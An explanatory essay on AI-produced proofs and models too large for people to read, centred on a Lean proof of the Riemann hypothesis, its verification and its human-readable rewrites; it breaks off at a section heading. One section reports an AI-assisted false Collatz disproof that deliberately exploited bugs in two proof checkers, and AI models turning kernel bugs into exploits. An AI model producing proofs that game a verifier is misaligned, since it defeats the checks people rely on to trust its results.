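# When machine-made models become too complex for people to read, and whether writing them down still serves a purpose

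## What it means for a machine-made model to be unreadable

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and predictive models that no person reads in full. Science and engineering have long depended on written descriptions that people can read. Mathematicians publish proofs so that others can work through them, and programmers keep source code so that colleagues can fix it later. When a machine produces more than people can read, or writes in a form they cannot follow, it is unclear what purpose the written description still serves and what could replace a human reader.

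The problem comes up in several fields that seldom use the same terms for it. Mathematicians talk about understanding a proof, software engineers about code review, and machine-learning researchers about interpretability, the degree to which people can follow how a model reaches its output. Here, an artefact is anything a machine produces that a person might read, such as a proof, a program, a predictive model, the reasoning a language model writes out, or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's behaviour. An artefact is readable if a competent person can follow it in the time available and predict from it what it does or why it is right. A program may therefore be readable for a team with a year but unreadable for one reviewer with an afternoon.

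A written record is an artefact, or a description of one, expressed in symbols with fixed meanings, such as prose, equations, code or formal proof. It counts as a record even if nobody reads it. An exposition is an account written to help people understand why an artefact works. Plenty of ordinary software has a complete written record, its source code, but no exposition.

### Size, structure and concepts

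Some artefacts are unreadable simply because of their size. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this too much for any human to digest. A proof can be too long to read even though every step might be elementary, and extra readers would help, at least with the reading.

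Even a small neural network can be unreadable when its parts make no sense individually. Suppose a lamp lights whenever an odd number of twenty switches are on. If the switches are set at random, the lamp lights half the time whether switch 7 is on or off. Even knowing the positions of any nineteen switches leaves the chance at one half. Someone who studies the switches one at a time will conclude that none of them matters, although flipping any one of them always changes the outcome. The lamp is easy to understand for anyone who is given the rule, which fits in a sentence, but a trained network doesn't come with such a rule.

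Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, gives an example from particle physics. Top quarks are unstable, so physicists identify them from their decay products. The traditional method looks among those products for signs that physicists can name, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network that learns from simulated data, with no physics built in, does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few nameable quantities from the network, but Schwartz holds that the network always outperforms those quantities alone, and that its power comes from this gap. He doesn't quantify the gap, and physicists might narrow it by finding more quantities. Still, anyone who reads only the nameable quantities misses whatever the network gains by combining them with the rest.

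Schwartz also suspects that machines may use concepts for which people have no words. He compares these concepts to symmetry. Electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anybody knows about relativity, he points out, and physicists prize symmetries because they make the physics simpler for people. A machine with different limits might organise the same data around a more powerful concept, which people might never grasp. This is the hardest of the three causes to demonstrate, and Schwartz gives no example. When an explanation fails, an observer can't tell whether the listener lacks a word that somebody will later coin or lacks the capacity ever to use it. Schwartz's praise of good notation, such as Feynman diagrams, gives some reason for hope, since physicists once had to work without those diagrams.

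The remedy for unreadability depends on its cause. A proof that is too long can be shortened or divided among several readers. Neither remedy helps much with a network whose parts work only in combination, and neither supplies a concept that readers lack.

### How long the reading would take

A model's size can at least be used to estimate how long it would take to read, because software engineers have measured how fast people can inspect code, meaning read it closely for defects. The best-known guideline comes from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports on 2,500 of these reviews, covering 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to review at once. The resulting advice is to review 200 lines at a time and never more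 than 400, to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

The firm that sold Cisco its review software also analysed the data, so the figure needs support from other sources. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) suggests at most 10 pages of source code an hour, which is also 400 lines at 40 lines a page, and warns that inspectors cannot thoroughly understand the technical details at higher rates. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, support a slower pace of 200 lines an hour or less.

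The Riemann proof has about 17.4 million lines. Colleagues of Alpöge, again using Claude, have since published two shorter editions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for the one that puts readability first and about 76,000 for the compact one. At 400 lines an hour and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 22 years to read the original, 750 hours for the readable edition and 190 hours, a little under five weeks, for the compact one. Formal inspection, in which team members prepare separately and then go through the code together, takes far more work, about 40 person-years per million lines according to the University of Washington lecture slide *Inspection rate*.

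| Edition | One reader, 400 lines an hour | One reader, 200 lines an hour | Team inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4 million lines | about 22 years | about 43 years | about 700 person-years |
| 300,000 lines | 750 hours | 1,500 hours | 12 person-years |
| 76,000 lines | 190 hours | 380 hours | about 3 person-years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a 2,000-hour year means eight hours of inspection a day, and the Cisco advice allows little more than one hour at a stretch. A person who managed two one-hour sittings each working day would need about 87 years to read the original. Slow reading also misses defects. In the programs that Kemerer and Paulk analysed, 371 in one data set and 246 in the other, reviews at the recommended pace caught more than half of the defects in the code but missed many.

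The larger reservation is that inspection rates are for finding defects, and a person can confirm that every line follows from earlier ones without being able to say why the theorem is true. This matters more for Lean proofs, because the computer has already checked the steps and people read the text for other reasons. They could save many hours by skipping the routine passages, but they would first have to know which passages are routine. Length is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. The edition that Anthropic's researchers meant for readability is about four times as long as the compact one, so the hours in the table rank the two in the wrong order for anyone who wants to understand the argument. Techno-Science says of the cuts in general that less code does not make a proof easy to understand.

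### What a written record is for

People keep written records for five main purposes: to check an artefact, to understand it, to repair or reuse it, to teach it, and to hold someone responsible for it. Only some of these purposes need a human reader.

Checking is the task that least needs a human reader, at least for formal proofs. Lean's kernel, the small part of the software that checks whether each step follows from the rules, can go through every line of a proof that no person will finish reading. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the Riemann proof the day after its release, while the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. Software rarely comes with a check that strong. NASA still recommends that people inspect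 code generated by another program, above all in safety-critical systems, because the code's correctness may be hard to verify. NASA's standard also directs inspectors to the model the generator worked from and to the generator's settings, so part of the reading shifts from the code to what produced it.

Understanding and teaching both depend on a person grasping the content, so a record that nobody reads cannot achieve either by itself. It can still be the source for an explanation that a student may learn from without opening the original.

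Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, once helped the New York power company Con Edison predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. As she recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, the company's staff looked at one of the models, saw that it depended on the number of neutral cables, and objected that this factor did not belong there. They were right, and the cause was a flaw in the database that an accuracy score would not have helped them locate.

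A proof can be reused before people have fully reviewed it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 29 November 2026 the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of its method to a wider family of functions, before anyone had independently reviewed written-out versions of the Riemann proof in full. The extension still needs a human check in one place, because it assumes three outside results and somebody has to verify that the code states them as the mathematical literature does.

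Responsibility depends on a fixed record that people can consult later. NASA, for example, wants its contractors' inspection records to be available for audits. Most pages may never have a second reader, but an auditor can still use them to establish who inspected what and which defects they found. When something goes wrong, however, somebody must be able to read the relevant part. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on an unreadable model's output, the applicant can obtain proof of that output but no explanation for it.

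### Three stages of lost understanding

AI systems may also stop producing records of their reasoning. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI systems taking over AI research and which milestones would mark the change. One interviewee, a research scientist at a leading AI company, described three stages of lost understanding. In the first, people cannot understand how the model works at all. In the second, the model no longer uses a chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. People might still know how the model works, but they would have no reasoning to read. In the third, the model achieves things beyond human comprehension, and its best attempt to explain them would fail, just as an explanation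 of today's language models would fail with a ten-year-old.

This answer comes from one person in a study that invited 182 people and heard from 25, but the general worry is common among them. Field and colleagues found the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it in 17 of the transcripts. The stages make an odd sequence, since the second allows for knowledge that the first has already ruled out. They work better as separate losses of the mechanism, the written record, and the capacity to follow an explanation, which could happen in any order. Only the last clearly involves concepts beyond human reach, and the ten-year-old is a weak comparison for it because ten-year-olds can grow up to learn how language models work.

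### Accepting unreadable machines, or building readable ones

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues argue that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person. Schwartz likens this to a maxim often credited to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that anyone who cannot explain a piece of science to a child has not understood it. He replies that a child's mind and a Nobel laureate's are equally powerful on the scale of evolution, and that a better analogy is teaching calculus to a cat. He estimated that language models were growing about tenfold a year, whereas the humanoid brain took ten million years to triple in size. He expects the gap between what machines achieve and what people can interpret of it to keep widening, and he thinks people should accept this, much as they admire athletes who do things they themselves cannot.

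Schwartz's growth estimate is crude, as he admits, because it compares a model's parameters with a brain's synapses. The rest of his argument depends on the machine's predictions being testably correct. That is a fair assumption in particle physics, where the right answers are known in simulated data, so physicists can count a network's mistakes without understanding how it reaches its answers.

Rudin takes the opposite position and wants models for high-stakes decisions, such as biopsies, bail and loans, to be readable by design. Her group built neural networks for mammograms that must reach their conclusions by matching parts of a new image to parts of images from past cases. She told Quanta Magazine that these networks lost no accuracy against the benchmarks in computer vision. Her students and a physician then applied the method to brain recordings of critically ill patients within a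 couple of months. Rudin objects to the usual alternative of keeping an opaque model and attaching an explanation to it. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that was always right could replace the model.

That argument works against claims that an explanation is complete. It is weaker against partial explanations, which can be correct about what they cover without replacing the model. Rudin also concedes that readable models are much harder to train. She used to think the effort was wasted on low-stakes uses, but she changed her mind because of ChatGPT. She now thinks opaque language models are harder to control and so more likely to help spread misinformation.

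Schwartz and Rudin disagree about whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. Schwartz says it always does, and Rudin reports a case where it did not. Both may be right about their own field, but neither has shown much about long proofs or general-purpose language models, which Rudin calls very difficult to understand. They also have different kinds of error in mind. A physicist whose network mislabels some particles loses a little precision and can measure how much, but a prisoner kept in jail because of a model can't tell from its average accuracy whether it was right about him. Rudin has the better argument for decisions of that kind, because the testing Schwartz relies on gives the prisoner nothing he can contest.

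## The Riemann Hypothesis proof: seventeen million lines checked without being read

Schwartz relies on testing to justify accepting unreadable machines, but a test covers only the examples somebody tries. A formal proof is written so fully that a program can check every step. If the checker works and the theorem means what people think it means, the conclusion holds in every case, even if nobody has followed the argument. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most prominent result that mathematicians have accepted on those terms.

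The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s). For s greater than 1, it is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., and mathematicians extend it to every complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) except 1. The function is zero at the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that those other zeros all have a real part of one half.

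The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million.

### A proof without a paper

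Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 Lean files in the release. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the release is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Its five theorems also cover the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe the primes in regular sequences such as those ending in 7.

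The files came with a short announcement but no paper. Alpöge explained that he had a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, and that he thought it wrong to post a vast machine-written text that nobody could read. He wrote that he had produced one anyway for his own amusement, with more than 250,000 pages and a first theorem that began with the observation that any number other than one half is either larger or smaller than one half. He also warned that he might have made many less than ideal choices in the argument, and he expected short versions to follow fairly quickly. Unnecessary steps would not make the proof invalid, since a checker can verify them as readily as necessary ones.

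Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared the draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it. Programs checked Alpöge's 17 million lines in about a day.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a small function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. To check the proof, Lean only has to confirm that the function returns the right kind of pair. Proofs of hard theorems work the same way but combine a great many such objects.

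Authors seldom write these objects out. They write commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and Lean's software expands the commands into a complete proof object. That software is large and may contain mistakes, and an AI system that wrote the commands may have been guessing. Neither should matter, because the kernel still has to check the finished object. It checks definitions and theorems one at a time against the rules of logic and what it has already accepted, and rejects any that do not fit. By the time it accepts the last theorem, it has checked the whole chain of reasoning back to the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof.

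Lean has three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians group equivalent things and treat each group as a single object. The third is the axiom of choice, which lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, but Lean then records the gap as an extra axiom. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a person can read the list in seconds, however long the proof is.

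### Four criteria

"Checked in Lean" can mean several things, some of them worth little. On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four criteria on his blog, the Xena Project. The statement must be the right one, the code must compile (Lean must process all of it without errors), the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, explains how the proof met each criterion.

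Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the statement of the hypothesis, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In that statement, whenever ζ(s) is zero and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, the real part of s is one half. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta an arbitrary value at 1, where it normally has none. The exception for 1, which may look suspicious to a mathematician, keeps that value out of the hypothesis.

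Dozens of people compiled the library, and all got the same exported proof file. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used the university's servers to compile all 175,187 files. He also scanned the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and found that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

To establish which theorem the code proves, the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, then compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools, comparator and con-leche. According to comparator's instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a "challenge" file that states the theorem without a proof and a "solution" file that contains the submitted proof. The user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit. The comparison protects against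 a library that redefines a familiar term somewhere in its 17 million lines.

Checking the proof's validity took the most tools. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and in a malicious file these might tamper with the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked an export of the proof, a plain list of definitions and proof objects with no executable code. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did con-leche, con-ron and several checkers that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Rubinstein also ran nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, on the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) that the five theorems depend on, and found no errors.

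Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model that found the proof. That would be awkward if his were the only verification, but he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the run, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others ran their own checks.

### What people still have to read

None of these programs can check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13. This is usually stated as follows: for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N for which p + 2 is also prime. In the notation below, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

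```
intended:  ∀ N, ∃ p, p > N ∧ (Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2))
written:   ∀ N, ∃ p, p > N → (Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2))
```

The lines differ in one symbol. The second has an arrow meaning "if … then" in place of "and", so it only states that, for every N, some p would be a twin prime if it were larger than N. Zero always works as p, because it is never larger than N and logicians count a conditional as true when its condition is false. The kernel would accept a correct one-line proof of the second statement, even though the twin prime conjecture is still an open problem. Comparator would accept it too if the challenge file contained the same mistake.

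An author could also write the intended line correctly but define `Prime` to mean "odd". Then 2N + 1 is always a valid choice for p, and the proof is again short and correct. To rule this out, somebody has to read the definitions as well as the theorem, and then the definitions they depend on.

A formal statement can differ harmlessly from the informal one, but only a reader can tell whether the difference is harmless. The American Institute of Mathematics lists open problems about the zeta function in Lean, including the conjecture that its nontrivial zeros are simple, meaning that the function's derivative is not zero at those points. The Lean version covers every zero, including those at the negative even numbers. According to a comment, the proof for these is classical, so the formal statement is a little broader than the conjecture but no harder to prove.

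The reading needed for the Riemann hypothesis is short, and much of it predates the proof. People can test a definition by proving familiar facts from it, and Mathlib contains several such proofs about zeta, including one of Euler's result that ζ(2) equals π²/6. A badly wrong definition would probably have made one of these facts unprovable. The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone interested in the generalized version has to read more. Rubinstein prints the Lean text of all five theorems and explains why they have their intended meaning.

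### A false disproof that passed two checkers

Four months before the release, Lean's kernel had accepted a proof of something false. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that the conjecture concerns starting with any whole number, halving it if it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding one. It says that repeating these steps always leads to 1. Kumar had produced his code with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" and passed both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda.

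Lean's developers confirmed the fault in their 28 July release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. Comparator did not prevent this. The note credits Kumar with the discovery but doesn't mention Collatz. The link to Collatz comes from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

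The fault was in how the kernel handled types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for each of these. If the original had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof had an ill-formed expression in such a parameter. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, so the proof used a program to send its declaration directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

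Nanoda did check the neglected spot, but it had an unrelated bug, which its maintainer had fixed a week before the report on Lean's kernel. The disproof deliberately exploited both bugs, using a hidden expression that the older version of nanoda would accept. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

This weakens the usual argument for using several checkers, which Hindustan Times reports as the claim that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Separate programs rarely share a bug by accident, but someone trying to get past two checkers only needs a proof that exploits a different bug in each. Separate programs also aren't always fully independent. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself so that its correctness can be proved, and the work had already exposed one soundness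 bug, a fault that lets a false proof through. Yet Lean4Lean also had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of these types was ported from the official kernel.

AI models have also become good at finding such weaknesses. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the developers fixed it on 22 July. That bug did not affect comparator. A month later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) listed several more. OpenAI's internal models found one of them, and an OpenAI agent turned it into two exploits, both of which nanoda caught. Nanoda missed a bogus proof that exploited another of the bugs. Each fix makes the kernel safer, but finding so many bugs in one summer suggests that there were many left to find.

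Understanding AI concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That leaves out the chance that the theorem was misstated, and after July simultaneous bugs are no longer a purely theoretical worry. The best protection against such bugs is a formal proof that the checker can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Both con-leche and con-ron come with one. Unlike a test suite, such a proof covers bugs that nobody has thought of. In the November 2026 round of the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of 36 entries in languages from Rust to COBOL, the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but a Fortran checker accepted six. Even a checker that has been proved correct depends on a compiler and a processor that people have to trust, and some program has to check the proof of its correctness.

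Kumar's disproof of Collatz was also easy to expose. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, which describes a bet on the subject, Kumar published it partly to promote his company, and anyone who reviewed the code, including Claude, could find the cheat. The person proposing the bet expects a false proof to survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year, and the other party disagrees. A cheat would be much harder to find in a library of 17 million lines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also raise less suspicion, because mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true for decades, while a disproof of Collatz is startling enough to make people look for the trick.

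After July, acceptance by one checker is weak evidence if whoever wrote the proof, person or machine, may have been searching for flaws in that checker. The evidence for the Riemann proof is much stronger, because several up-to-date checkers accepted it, including two with correctness proofs. When Anthropic's researchers rewrote the proof in 76,000 lines, six kernels accepted the new version too, which would be surprising if the original had depended on an exotic bug. This evidence makes it reasonable to believe the theorem, but acceptance by Lean's official kernel alone would not have.

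### Earlier proofs beyond human checking

Mathematicians had to decide whether to trust a computer in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer work through them. Critics objected that nobody could check the calculation by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier answered much of that objection by formalising both the written argument and the computation in the proof assistant Coq.

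Thomas Hales had a harder time with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack oranges. In 1998 he announced a proof that combined some 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify the calculations. The journal published it anyway, and Hales began work on a formal proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014.

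A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue without making any triple all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but becomes impossible once 7,825 is included. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes, far more than Alpöge's, but it consists almost entirely of cases that a computer ruled out one after another. Someone who read it all would still not learn why the limit falls at 7,825.

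The nearest precedent came eleven weeks before Alpöge's release. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced the proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. Anthropic's technical report on the run adds that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only line of mathematics or Lean they wrote was the statement of the theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. The proof has 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them.

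Buzzard, who had led a community effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled Anthropic's code himself. In a statement that the user arjie quotes in jlebar's Hacker News thread (2026), he called the work extraordinary and said that such machine-written proofs were now robust enough to build on. According to The Next Web, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

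Those two judgements are compatible, because the Fermat proof was a translation of an existing argument. Andrew Wiles published that 129-page argument in 1995, and experts spent months verifying it. Xena's *FLT*, Buzzard's own account, notes that Claude followed a well-known exposition of it from the same year. Anyone who wants to know why Fermat's theorem is true can read Wiles or the exposition and ignore the 13 million lines. Alpöge's proof had no such paper or exposition when it was released, so the Lean code was the only complete account of the argument.

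### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The institute requires more than verification in Lean. A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematical publication of worldwide repute, or in another form that the institute's scientific advisers approve. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must have won general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge released code and an announcement in November 2026, so unless the institute changes its rules, it can't award him the prize before late 2028. For a journal article, somebody would also have to write the argument out for people to read.

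## The same proof rewritten for people

Anyone turning Alpöge's proof into a journal article had to start from code with almost no explanation. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Mathematicians and programmers began writing shorter, clearer versions within hours of the release. By early December 2026 they had two much shorter Lean editions and several prose accounts, most of which AI systems had helped to write.

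### Deleting code and replacing arguments

Alpöge admitted that much of the original was padding. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying "I really was yoloing a lot in there" and betting that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. Machine-written proofs are often bloated because developers usually reward proving systems for correct proofs, but not for short ones. For example, Seed-Prover's proof for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines of Lean, about 16 times the length of the informal proof.

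Volunteers tried to shorten the proof in a project called rh-trim, which removed code that the five final theorems don't depend on. ITHome reports that this cut at most about 8 per cent, which would have left about 16 million lines, and that the trimmed version never compiled.

The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including well-established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean's library. A deletion program has to keep every tool the argument uses, even one it barely uses. Suppose someone proves that 2 + 2 is even by first proving that the sum of any two even numbers is even. Every line contributes to the result, so the program can't delete anything, but a person could replace the proof with 2 + 2 = 2 × 2.

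Finding that kind of shortcut takes a new argument. Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, led the rewriting that produced the 76,000-line and 300,000-line editions of 25 November. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave directions and suggestions. Sernau said he couldn't disclose much about the method, but he outlined it. They replaced each definition with its full contents until the proof was one long, flat chain of steps. This exposed redundant steps that had been in separate files. They could then simplify those steps before packing the result into definitions again. Some parts needed entirely different mathematics. For example, the new editions omit everything in the original related to Vandiver's conjecture, an open problem in algebraic number theory.

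Rewriting a proof this drastically would normally risk introducing errors. But researchers can automatically check that changes to a formal proof haven't damaged the reasoning, as Techno-Science points out. The original code was therefore a useful starting point even though nobody had read it all. The compact edition is much easier to work with. It takes one or two hours to build on an ordinary computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one. It also has an open-source licence, which the original lacked.

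### Why the edition for readers is longer

Most of the readable edition's extra length is in the Lean code itself. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times the compact edition's 76,000. With comments and blank lines, ITHome gives the totals as 477,000 and 113,000, so lines that aren't code make up 37 per cent of the readable edition and 33 per cent of the compact one.

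A small example shows how code can become longer and clearer at once. Both of these proofs establish that 2ab is never greater than a² + b² for real numbers a and b:

```
theorem compact (a b : ℝ) : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]

theorem readable (a b : ℝ) : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have e : (a - b)^2 = a^2 - 2*a*b + b^2 := by ring
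  rw [e] at h
  linarith
```

In the first, the author gives Lean the fact that (a − b)² can't be negative and leaves an automatic procedure to find the rest. In the second, the author multiplies out the square, puts the result into the inequality and rearranges it. The second proves the same thing and is five times as long, but a reader can see how that fact leads to the answer. Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to minimise code and gave the other a clearer structure, so written-out steps like these probably account for much of the difference between the two editions.

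The readable edition also has guides to help people navigate it. Claude wrote those too, and Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof, so an explanation could misdescribe correct code without causing an error. Sernau's team warned on release that no mathematician had read the new proof in full.

### What the prose accounts explain

Rubinstein set out to write the argument as ordinary number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His working guide had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality he labels (M), an upper bound on a weighted sum over the powers of primes.

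An inequality about primes can settle a question about zeros because each zero adds a wave to sums of this kind. Ignoring constant factors, the height of the wave at x is x raised to the real part of the zero. When x is a trillion, a zero with real part 0.5 adds a wave about a million high, and one with real part 0.7 adds a wave about 250 million high. If the sum never rises much above the square root of x, no zero can have real part 0.7. The relevant zeros are symmetrical about one half, so ruling out a real part of 0.7 also rules out 0.3.

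Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into fourteen components and locates the difficulty in the upper bound. The bound only needs to be proved on stretches such as the one from 10,000 to 1,000,000, as long as there are suitable stretches arbitrarily far out. Two programs have separately checked that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the bound holds.

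To prove the bound, Alpöge started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had studied an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Stepanov built a function with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, and therefore how many points there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested setting the number of lifts to the square root of the sum's length, so a sum up to a million would use about 1,000 lifts.

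Root.cz describes a central idea of the proof as a tension between high divisibility and limited size. The same tension appears with ordinary whole numbers. A positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be at least 1,048,576, so to prove that a non-negative whole number is zero, it is enough to show that it is divisible by 2²⁰ and smaller than 1,048,576.

Rubinstein's guide doesn't yet contain a proof of (M). He reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright, although he works through the simplest case in full and lists what he still has to write. Readers can see how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from the thirteen statements, but for now they have to take the statements on trust.

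A much shorter account, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), appeared on 2 December. It derives the hypothesis from an average of a prime sum at the fourth powers, 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, wrote the six-page note with ChatGPT's help. She multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that each sampled value stands in for the numbers up to the next one. If this average grows slowly enough, the Riemann hypothesis must be true. Holtz says she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound the argument needs, which is the hardest part.

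Early accounts generally stopped at about this point. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten appeared within 24 hours but covered only the outer 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. The key idea was in what he calls the theta tower, and his team had to extract it layer by layer. Several dozen AI agents worked on this for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. Slijepčević believes the result was the first prose version of the whole proof. Root.cz lists two other long reconstructions, a 1,687-page one from the rh-lean-roadmap project and a 1,155-page one by Naskręcki.

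The Zagreb team also identified whose mathematics the proof uses. Slijepčević says that some key steps depend on results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names don't appear in the Lean code. The kernel can check the proof without that information, but a mathematician can use it to find the original papers and learn how those results came about.

The prose versions lack the code's guarantee, because Lean can't check whether an AI system has translated a step correctly into English or Croatian. A bad translation could give readers a wrong idea of why the theorem is true, though it wouldn't make the theorem false.

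### Whether anyone has read the proof

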